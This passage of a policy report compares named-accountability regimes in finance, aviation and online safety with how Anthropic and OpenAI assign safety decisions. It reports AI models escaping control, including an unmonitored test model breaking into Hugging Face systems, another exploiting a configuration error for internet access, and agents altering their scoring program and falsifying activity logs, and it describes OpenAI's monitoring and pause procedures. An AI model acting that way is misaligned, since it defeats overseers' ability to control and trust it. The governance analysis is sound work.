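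The named manager must play a significant role in deciding how the company complies with the Act or in managing that work. This should prevent a company from naming a junior employee just to bear the liability. But a head of compliance could qualify, and she may be able to produce any document Ofcom wants without having the power to change the product.

Section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, makes the named manager guilty of an offence if the company commits one of four offences relating to the notice and she failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. These are failing to comply, giving false information, supplying encrypted information, and destroying or altering information. She has a defence if she did not know the company had named her, or if she had held the post too briefly to do anything about a failure to comply.

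| What the company does | Can the named manager be guilty under section 110? |
|---|---|
| Replies fully and truthfully that it has no age checks | No, though Ofcom can fine the company for having none |
| Names her and commits the offence of giving false information | Yes, unless she took all reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Names her and commits the offence of destroying information | Yes, on the same condition |
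| Ignores the notice completely | No, because it has not named anybody |

The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) called this a "highly unusual form of individual criminal liability" while the bill was before Parliament. Ministers wanted it because Ofcom cannot judge whether a platform is safe if the company withholds or falsifies the evidence. A court can also decide whether a company answered a letter much more easily than whether its service was safe enough. In January 2023 dozens of Conservative MPs pressed the government to make managers criminally liable for failing to protect children. The government agreed to add another offence but tied it to defying an order from Ofcom.

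Besides liability over information and audit notices, an officer can be liable if the company commits an offence through her consent, connivance or neglect, and in certain circumstances over a duty to protect children. The law firm RPC writes in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* that this is not "wholesale criminal liability" for directors.

### Fines, but no reported prosecutions

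Neither Ofcom nor the government has reported a prosecution of a named manager. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how many companies the authorities had prosecuted under the Act. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), gave the number of investigations and fines but mentioned no prosecutions. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), from August, describes the regulator's tools, including warning letters, audits, fines and measures to disrupt a company's business, but does not mention the criminal liability of managers.

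Ofcom has had opportunities. By late February 2026 it had sent 197 information notices just to businesses with American addresses, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). In September it fined the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for inadequate age checks and £30,000 for not answering an information notice on time, and it could add £200 for each day the information remained missing. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* records these penalties, all of which fall on the provider.

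Ofcom has struggled to collect fines from companies. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety reports 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers have paid, and their £135,000 is less than 2% of the total. Most of the smaller services Ofcom has pursued are overseas, and some have deliberately registered in places where company records contain little information.

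Personal liability is hard to enforce when a company has no British assets, because the manager is usually abroad too, a difficulty that the criminal lawyer Henrietta Ronson raised in New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026). Griffiths writes that Ofcom may struggle even to identify individuals on whom it can serve proceedings. The Act makes this worse by relying on the company to supply the name, so a company can protect its managers from section 110 by not replying at all, even though a bad reply would expose one of them.

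The large technology firms are different because they have assets in Britain, employ lawyers and respond to the regulator. For them the offence probably does some good that the figures don't capture, because an executive who knows that her name is on the reply has a reason to read it first. This helps a regulator that depends on honest answers. But she answers for whether the reply describes the platform accurately and completely, and somebody else may decide how dangerous the platform is.

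### Extending the offence to defied orders

Parliament has begun to widen managers' liability. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. Ofcom can order a platform to comply, and defying the order is a crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). Moore's *Tech bosses could be held criminally liable if sites do not remove* reported that, when the government proposed the offence, it said senior executives without a reasonable excuse could go to prison. For unlawful weapons content, platforms must also appoint a content manager as a contact for law enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The police should therefore have a named contact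 in advance, which section 103 does not guarantee to Ofcom.

Punishing managers for defying an order avoids the main objection to punishing them for an unsafe service, which is that nobody can say in advance exactly how safe a service must be. An order specifies what the manager must do and by when, so she can hardly claim that she did not know. But Ofcom has to investigate and reach a decision before it can issue one, and the images may have been online for months by then. Griffiths suggests giving Ofcom a new power to require interim action in urgent cases. If Parliament attached personal liability to those interim orders too, a manager would have a clear duty while there was still time to prevent some of the harm.

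## Who answers for safety decisions at frontier AI companies today

Frontier AI companies have largely chosen for themselves who answers for safety, whereas Ofcom can require a platform to name a manager who answers for its replies to the regulator. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes safety decisions together with a Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes them or picks someone else to do so.

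Both companies describe these roles in voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI.

### The officer at Anthropic

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In 2026 it made the promise to pause depend partly on what its competitors do, but it kept the officer. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes the officer responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or release a model, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

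An officer who can withhold approval has more power than a safety department that can only comment on other people's choices. It is less clear how much control Anthropic's officer has over money. The job includes overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", which could mean controlling a budget or only objecting to one. Suppose staff need two more weeks to investigate a worrying test result, using computers that the company has promised to a product team. Someone with the authority of an airline's accountable manager could reassign the computers, while Anthropic's officer might have to ask the chief executive.

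Anthropic bases its most important decisions on a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts assess the dangers of its models, such as whether one could help somebody with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and their colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for plans to train or release models. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to elect a majority of its directors.

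The policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The officer can veto a model's release if both have to approve it, but is only a senior adviser if the chief executive can settle the matter. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can dismiss them. A veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the officer. In British military aviation the regulator endorses each duty holder, and in banking the regulator approves each senior manager, so an outsider at least examines the choice.

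The policy describes the post without naming the person who holds it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. A co-founder has the standing to stop a launch, which a junior compliance officer would not. But he also has much to lose if the company falls behind, and a chief science officer has his own reasons to want research to continue. The *Columbia* board wanted engineers who had authority and were independent of the people worrying about schedules, and one person rarely has both the authority and the independence.

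### When the board has to approve

Anthropic's board and the Trust must explicitly approve a risk report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. Thompson rejected a similar excuse, that somebody else would have done it anyway. Anthropic does allow the argument, but the two people who run the process cannot accept it on their own.

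This is a sensible rule, since the argument will be most tempting when the company is under pressure from a rival. But someone still has to decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in a particular case. The officer interprets the policy, and so may be deciding whether their own decision needs board approval.

Most of the other checks come after a decision or apply only in certain conditions. Outside experts must review a report if it meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that could replace the company's whole research staff or has dramatically sped up AI progress, and Anthropic must have removed so much from the report that the public cannot judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. It gained this power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers, according to the company's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers receive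 the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the officer have usually decided. Reviewers can't stop a release, though they can embarrass Anthropic in public.

Staff can report a breach of the policy to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a member of the board. The board hears about reported breaches every quarter. Anthropic also shares the complete risk report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for two people to hide a bad assessment. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received the complete report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive, which is a fair reason, but the change also leaves fewer people able to object.

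### What the officer could be blamed for

A British bank manager can be held to the duty to take reasonable steps only if the bank has broken a rule. Anthropic's officer would be hard to judge in the same way because much of the company's policy consists of aims rather than rules. Anthropic describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments", and it does not promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry unless others do. It has promised to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the danger is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

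Anthropic reasonably argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will determine how fast AI develops, and the world may be no safer. The drawback is that an officer who let a dangerous model through could often say that the policy allowed it.

The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Some changes gave outsiders more power, and others revised the threshold for a highly capable model, which has proved hard to define. An investigator would need to know which version applied on the day of a decision, much as the FCA needs to know who held a post at the time.

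In its published review of its first year, Anthropic reported two small lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. The company judged that the danger was minimal and did not blame anyone. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that a tight deadline had encouraged rushed work. Not blaming anyone for a three-day delay is consistent with a just culture, but the review doesn't cover what would happen to an officer who approved a release without reading the results.

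An outside firm now checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its decisions were right. The experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed support judging people by their process, but QinetiQ could have followed a procedure perfectly and still approved a safety case it hadn't read.

### OpenAI's chief executive and his advisers

OpenAI comes closer to the aviation model. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive "or a person designated by them" makes every final decision about a release and accepts any remaining risk. The same person must provide the resources for the safeguards, so the chief executive cannot blame someone else for a lack of funding.

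Before a release the framework covers, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews evidence on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The group can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It can't delay a decision by withholding its advice, because the leadership may decide without it. The leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who decides for the group if its members disagree.

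The group is thus in much the same position as an airline's compliance monitoring manager. The framework also asks it to make its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the danger. That may stop advisers from demanding unnecessary safeguards, but it could also discourage a member who hopes for another year in the group from recommending that OpenAI cancel a launch.

OpenAI's board is the stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can examine decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, then chaired by Zico Kolter, would be able to delay a launch over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*), though it can do so only if someone tells it about the problem in time. This power is broader than the one Anthropic's policy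 gives its board, which has to approve a risk report only in the marginal-risk cases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate |
| Named in the policy? | By post only | By post only, and the designated person can be anyone |
| Control of resources | Officer oversees whether there are enough | Whoever decides must also provide them |
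| Main internal advice | Experts who draft and criticise the risk report | Safety Advisory Group, which cannot block a decision |
| Board's role | Approves cases based on marginal risk and learns of others afterwards | Can reverse any decision |
| Outsider who must approve the appointment | None in the policy | None in the framework |
| Outsider who can remove the person | None in the policy | None in the framework |

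The phrase "or a person designated by them" in OpenAI's framework needs more care. Suppose the chief executive is travelling and asks the head of a product team to decide whether to release a model. If the model then causes serious harm, the chief executive could point to the head of product, who could point to the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A British bank would have settled this in advance, because a senior manager who delegates a task remains responsible for it. OpenAI could adopt the same rule in one sentence. It promises to publish its reasoning for a major release, and it could also name the person who made the decision.

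OpenAI has also been adding advisers. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025 the company planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists. These specialists may well notice dangers that employees miss. But extra overseers bring the danger Thompson warned of, so it helps that the framework leaves the decision with one person.

### A test that nobody was monitoring

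The chief executive's responsibility for releases was of little use in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

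OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a fuller account. The company had focused its monitoring on models its own staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code.

This was a boundary area of the kind Leplat described. The Safety Advisory Group reviews models before release, and the framework requires additional safeguards during development only for models that have reached, or are likely to reach, its highest danger level, "Critical". Responsibility for a test of an unreleased model below that level might therefore belong to neither the researchers who ran it nor the staff who prepared models for release. Either someone decided which runs to monitor, or no one considered the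 question. The framework's list of decision-making roles does not assign that decision to anyone in particular.

Constantin calls Pachocki the person responsible for predicting what the models will do, but that is a journalist's description of his job. Pachocki's explanation was candid, but he gave it to the public, which cannot discipline him. The chief executive and the board are better placed to do that, though the public cannot know what either of them asked him.

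### Three teams and half an hour

After the break-in, OpenAI introduced a much stricter system. Automated detectors monitor the internal activity of its more capable models whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Other AI systems investigate anything suspicious. If they find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

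The best part of this rule is that work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe. In most companies, a person who wants to halt expensive work has to prove that it is dangerous. Under this rule, an engineer who stops a costly run is following instructions, so stopping it should hurt her standing less than if she had acted on her own judgement.

The weakness is that three teams receive the alert, and the published rule gives none of them the final duty to act. If the three were players in the volunteer's dilemma who could not communicate, and acting meant giving up one-tenth of the benefit, all three would hold back 3.2% of the time. OpenAI's teams can call one another, so they should do far better. But the research team may both have the most to lose from a pause and know the most about the run, so the others could easily wait for its opinion. OpenAI would lose nothing by naming one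 person on each shift who must stop the work if the half hour runs out, and by letting the others stop it sooner.

The speed of human decisions matters because people now take longer to respond than the system that stops a model. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something suspicious, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. A newer system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, people will take about a hundred times as long as Control Room.

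The monitoring also needs someone who controls the budget, because OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A research manager with a deadline could want that capacity for other work. Under the framework, the chief executive or the designated person has to provide it, so cutting it should require a decision from the person who accepts the risk.

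### A promise without an owner

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the same framework that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not made that update by 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework.

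OpenAI may have found it hard to write rules for abilities that no model had yet shown, and Astra may have improved faster than expected. But the framework also assigned nobody to watch for the approaching threshold and start the revision. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes that other people propose. The phrase "we expect to" doesn't identify who is responsible, so no particular person has to explain why a revision wasn't made in time.

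A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a similar gap. Published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, it allows the Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership and the holders of five posts, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, to propose changes, but it doesn't require any of them to do so. The legal department decides which updates are necessary. This is better than relying on people to come forward voluntarily, though lawyers are more likely to notice a change in the law than a new model capability.

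Reorganisation can make such gaps worse. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and moved its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Twelve executives had also left the company since January, according to a Business Insider count quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

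A company may have good reasons to split up a safety team. Leveson thinks that isolated safety departments achieve little, and specialists who sit with the researchers may hear about problems sooner. But somebody then has to make sure each of the old team's duties has a new owner, which nobody did when the US task force in Iraq lost its liaison post. Handover notes like those in British banking would take an AI company little effort, and they would be particularly useful if it had just divided its experts on catastrophic risk among several departments.

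### Who decided to stop

OpenAI has shown that it can pause development over safety concerns. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. This was the first time it had paused any part of development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). IT之家 reported that the company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access.

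These decisions were expensive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and they count against the view that executives will never stop unless the law threatens them personally. They are weaker evidence that the company would stop in time, because the August pause followed a break-in at another company and the September pause followed an escape. Fortune notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level, so the leadership was partly carrying out a decision it had made in calmer circumstances. This is a reason to make such decisions early.

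Under the framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decisions, and the board can overrule them. OpenAI announced the August pause as a decision by the company, without naming anyone. Knowing who made it would help outsiders judge how well the ordinary process works. That process worked if the chief executive paused the training on his staff's advice. If the board had to overrule him, the process failed and the board acted as the last check, so outsiders would have reason to worry about the next danger that does not reach the board.

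Naming the person would also be fairer to them. When the RAF grounded the Red Arrows' Hawks in 2011, the public could learn that the operating duty holder had made the decision. A named manager who makes the unpopular decision to delay a product can get credit for it, and her successors can see that someone in that post has done it before. If the company announces every pause as its own, the manager takes the criticism inside the company without getting public credit.

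OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout a model's training, according to IT之家. The safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, shows how this can go wrong. An AI safety case needs a single owner just as much, because its evidence will come from many teams and probably from AI systems too. Anthropic warns that AI systems could one day do much of the analysis in a risk assessment and manipulate the results.

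### The law names companies

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act draw partly on company frameworks like Anthropic's. In California and the EU, the main duties fall on the developer as a company.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance to implement it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annualized revenue in August was more than $40 billion, according to The Next Web, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about 13 minutes of its revenue. The Act is valuable because it makes a company's promises enforceable, but it does not require the company to name an individual who will face personal consequences if it breaks them.

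The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a commitment on allocating responsibility that distinguishes between overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company can satisfy the commitment by making the executives who run research or products own the risks and assigning the monitoring to an executive who runs neither. This is close to what Leveson and the *Columbia* board recommended. An Anthropic officer who is also chief science officer would be better suited to owning the risks than to monitoring that work.

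The Code therefore leads companies to assign duties to particular executives, but it doesn't make those executives personally liable. Fines under the AI Act are imposed on the provider of the model. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, although the Act still applies to the company.

OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian Act and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The document identifies only the responsible companies, but it is a public summary, and the version for regulators may well name individual executives.

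That arrangement partly resembles the one at Flightline, the small Spanish airline that formally answered for flights whose crews another business chose. The Preparedness Framework gives final decisions on releases to OpenAI's chief executive. The Irish directors may be able to keep a model out of Europe, but they probably could not halt a training run in the United States, and a model can do damage before anybody releases it. To find out whether they could, a European regulator could use a test that would have exposed the arrangement at Cork: ask the engineers on duty whose instruction would make them stop the run, then look for that person's name in the documents OpenAI has filed.

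## What the cases have in common, and whether frontier AI safety decisions fit

An inspector could check for authority at OpenAI by asking its engineers whose instruction would make them stop a training run. Regimes that name a person also differ in what that person answers for, who approves the appointment, how a regulator judges the person's conduct and what happens after a failure. There is no strong evidence that any of these regimes prevents harm.

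| Regime | Matter covered | Authority | Outside approval | Standard of conduct | Sanction | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation: accountable manager | Everything the approved company does | Controls money and staff | UK regulator approves a change of manager at an airline | Keep the company within the rules | Company can lose its approval | Weak: accidents fell for many reasons at once |
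| British military flying: duty holder | Risk to life from aircraft under their command | Can stop routine flying, but may not control the repair budget | Regulator endorses operating and delivery duty holders | Risk as low as reasonably practicable, and tolerable | Mainly loss of the post or a career, plus any liability under other laws | Weak: a few accidents |
| UK banking: senior manager | A defined part of the bank | Should match the duty, though committees may control spending | Regulators approve each person | Reasonable steps | Fine or ban | Mixed: firms report better conduct, but there are few cases |
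| US accounts: certifying officers | Financial reports and the controls behind them | Chief executive and finance chief | None | Must not knowingly certify a false report | Up to 20 years in prison | Mixed: studies of share prices disagree |
| Australian banking: accountable persons | A defined part of the bank, sometimes shared | Senior executives and all directors | Registration only | Honesty, care and reasonable steps | Loss of deferred bonus, or disqualification | Best of the six, but with no comparison group |
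| UK online safety: named manager | Replies to the regulator's demands for information | Enough to get a demand answered | None | All reasonable steps | Criminal conviction | None yet: no reported prosecution |

### What a named person needs

The failures under these regimes show that a named person needs a clearly defined duty, authority and good information. Someone can answer for a set of accounts or for the fees on late mortgage payments. But four businesses had divided up the running of the flight that crashed at Cork, and the manager who formally answered for it did not choose the crew, so he lacked both a clear duty and authority. The general in Iraq had authority but poor information, and he believed that a radar aircraft was tracking helicopters it had lost.

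The person also needs a known standard of care, so that she knows in advance what she has to do. A duty holder can work out whether a heat shield is worth its price, and Carlos Abarca could have known that he should ask for the last test results before he vouched for TSB's supplier. Finally, the regulator has to understand the work, because otherwise it can judge only her paperwork.

These five conditions come mostly from failures, so they are better evidence of what a regime needs than of what will make it succeed. TSB met most of them in 2018. It had a clear duty, a senior manager and a capable regulator, but its customers still could not use their accounts.

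### Frontier AI against the five conditions

Some AI safety decisions are made at a definite time, such as the decision to start a large training run or release a model. But as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, somebody has chosen the training environments, picked the tests and classed certain incidents as minor. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, so a regime that covered only releases would not have covered it.

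Authority is easier to supply, because a board or a law can grant it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can stop a system) from institutional control (whether someone has the information, independence, time and authority to decide to stop it). OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, so its technical control is fairly good in that respect. Institutional control has to withstand strong financial pressure. The paper cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A manager who delays a model at Anthropic also delays some of the income needed to pay for those agreements.

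Reliable information is harder to get in frontier AI than in the older industries. Engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a United Nations scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A bank could be as slow to understand a problem, and the pressure gauge on a chemical tank may stick. But the panel also reported that the agents themselves tampered with the monitoring, by altering the program that scored them and falsifying their own activity logs.

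There is no agreed standard of care either. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals from industry, academia, civil society and government, and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that OpenAI put to policymakers for working out the quicker structural parts, above all a federal override of state laws, in far more detail than the ways of measuring danger, the definitions of thresholds and the institutions that would carry out assessments.

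Without those institutions, a regulator would struggle to judge an executive's decision. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He would let developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies may well learn faster than a government regulator, but they would compete for developers' business, which would give them a reason to be lenient. Ball's safeguards against this would have to work very well.

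Frontier AI therefore meets the conditions unevenly. A regulator could already judge whether an executive read a test report, ran the tests her company had promised or told the truth about an incident, but not yet reliably whether she was right to consider a model safe enough. A law that makes named individuals accountable should begin with the duties that somebody can check, and add harder ones as standards develop.

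### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The boundaries of AI decisions are uncertain, which is one reason to regulate companies rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to any developer that meets a test, such as spending a certain amount on AI research each year. The proposal responds to bills like California's SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the limit.

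Even counting the calculations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count a training run twice if it fails halfway and starts again, and whether it should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A company can also stay under a limit of 10²⁶ calculations by dividing its work among ten specialised models that use 4 × 10²⁵ each, though together they use four times the limit.

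Named accountability works better with rules for the whole company. A bank's statement of responsibilities describes an activity, such as mortgage lending, so it stays valid when the bank replaces one mortgage product with another. An AI company's head of research could likewise answer for training in general, so nobody would need to rewrite her duties for each model.

A spending test misses a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill based on a framework that uses both approaches. The framework covers developers that train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because the framework requires a very large model, the company with ten smaller models might not be covered,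 however much it spent.

A different argument for focusing on the company is that personal fault may be becoming outdated as a basis for liability. The legal scholar Martin Petrin points out that liability in many countries still depends on finding a human who did wrong. Finding one gets harder as AI systems act with more autonomy and in ways that are hard to explain. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) suggests that AI may eventually lead the law to hold companies accountable as a whole, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role.

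Petrin may be right about who should compensate the victims. A court can make a company pay without finding a guilty employee, as with the charity that owned the jammed fire door. But the charity still needed someone to check the door. Petrin also writes that the details of directors' and officers' duties concerning AI are unsettled, and written statements of responsibilities would help settle them.

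### Who would answer under current proposals

*Who Can Say No?* comes closest to proposing a named-accountability regime for AI developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every consequential decision, and they want a written record of it before the company acts. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would later include the outcome. An outside supervisor would see the whole record, and the public would see a summary that leaves out objectors' names to protect the objectors.

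A company could start publishing these summaries on its own. Later, a contract would let the supervisor stop certain training runs, releases and uses of AI agents. A pooled fund would pay for the supervisor's work so that no company could cut off the money. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The authors also accept that the theories they draw on do not establish that it would work.

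Weaker forms of individual accountability for AI safety already exist. An early text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Developers would have had to name people, but several people could have shared one broad duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether every key risk has a defined owner. It gave Anthropic 50% because the company had a Responsible Scaling Officer but had not specified whether the officer owned all its AI risks.

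Giorgos Tsetis wants AI executives to be punished if they knowingly release a dangerous system, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems, but not simply because a product fails. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he argues that executives can be personally liable for misstating revenue but not for taking serious risks with the public's safety. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is arguing for a burden on companies he partly owns. However, his evidence is his own recollection of one business, a hair growth supplement company he co-founded, where he says personal legal responsibility for the products kept him awake at night and made him a better manager.

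In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on AI agents that hack into computers. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". As MeriTalk describes it, though, the bill doesn't require companies to name in advance who is responsible for the safeguards, so prosecutors might struggle to identify anyone culpable, as British regulators did at UBS.

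American courts have sometimes convicted senior officers without proof that they knew about an offence. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites two Supreme Court cases that upheld such convictions for what employees had done, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). The authority condition applied here too, because an officer had a defence if he could show that he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

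Under Slabe's own proposal, a company would commit an offence if an AI system that it developed and deployed, even internally, caused harm above a set level. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would allow no such defence to a civil claim over a catastrophe, defined to include at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Slabe has some sympathy for strict civil liability but thinks a criminal conviction should distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

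These corporate duties could support a personal duty for executives. A British senior manager is guilty of failing to take reasonable steps only if her bank has broken a requirement, so a similar rule for AI executives would need requirements that bind AI companies. If Congress passed an offence like Slabe's, a regulator could ask which named person was responsible for the missing precautions.

### Five sample statements

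Suppose Calder AI, an invented frontier developer, has to file statements of responsibilities like a British bank's. It could divide its main safety decisions as follows:

| Area and post | Statement of responsibilities | Powers without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Training: head of research | "Every large training run, including the data, the tests during the run and the monitoring of any model that can use tools, until I hand the model over in writing." | Pause or end a run; move computing power to monitoring |
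| Internal deployment: head of engineering | "Every use of a model inside the company after that handover, including its use by other AI systems and any further tests." | Withdraw a model; shut down an agent |
| External release: head of product | "The decision to offer a model or a new ability to customers, and the safeguards on it. I read the full risk assessment before I decide." | Release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model |
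| Security: chief security officer | "Protecting our models from theft and keeping every test environment sealed, whoever runs the test." | Disconnect any system |
| Outside testing: head of assurance | "Giving outside evaluators enough access and time, and sending their full findings to the board and the regulator with a list of what they did not test." | Stop a release for five days |

Under his own statement, the chief executive would answer for funding all five areas, for settling disputes in writing and for any duty that the other statements leave out. Each person would have a deputy with the same power to stop work.

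The written handover is meant to close the gap that let OpenAI's July test run unmonitored. At Calder, either the head of research or the head of engineering is always responsible for a model under test. If the model escaped, the chief security officer would answer for the containment failure, and whichever head was responsible for the model would answer for failing to notice the escape.

### Four days before a launch

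It is Monday, and Calder is preparing to release a model on Friday. Calder's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can carry out half of a certain class of cyberattacks. In its own tests, the model succeeded at 44 of 100 tasks. The outside evaluator has finished six of its ten groups of tests and needs nine more days for the rest, which include the longest and most complicated attacks.

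A score of 44% is weak evidence for a pass because it rests on only 100 tasks. If those are a fair sample, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true figure could be 54%. Calder would need about 260 tasks to distinguish 44% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence. The score also depends on the time allowed for each task. Calder allowed one hour, but a determined customer could pay for ten, and Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that models like this often do better when they have more time to think.

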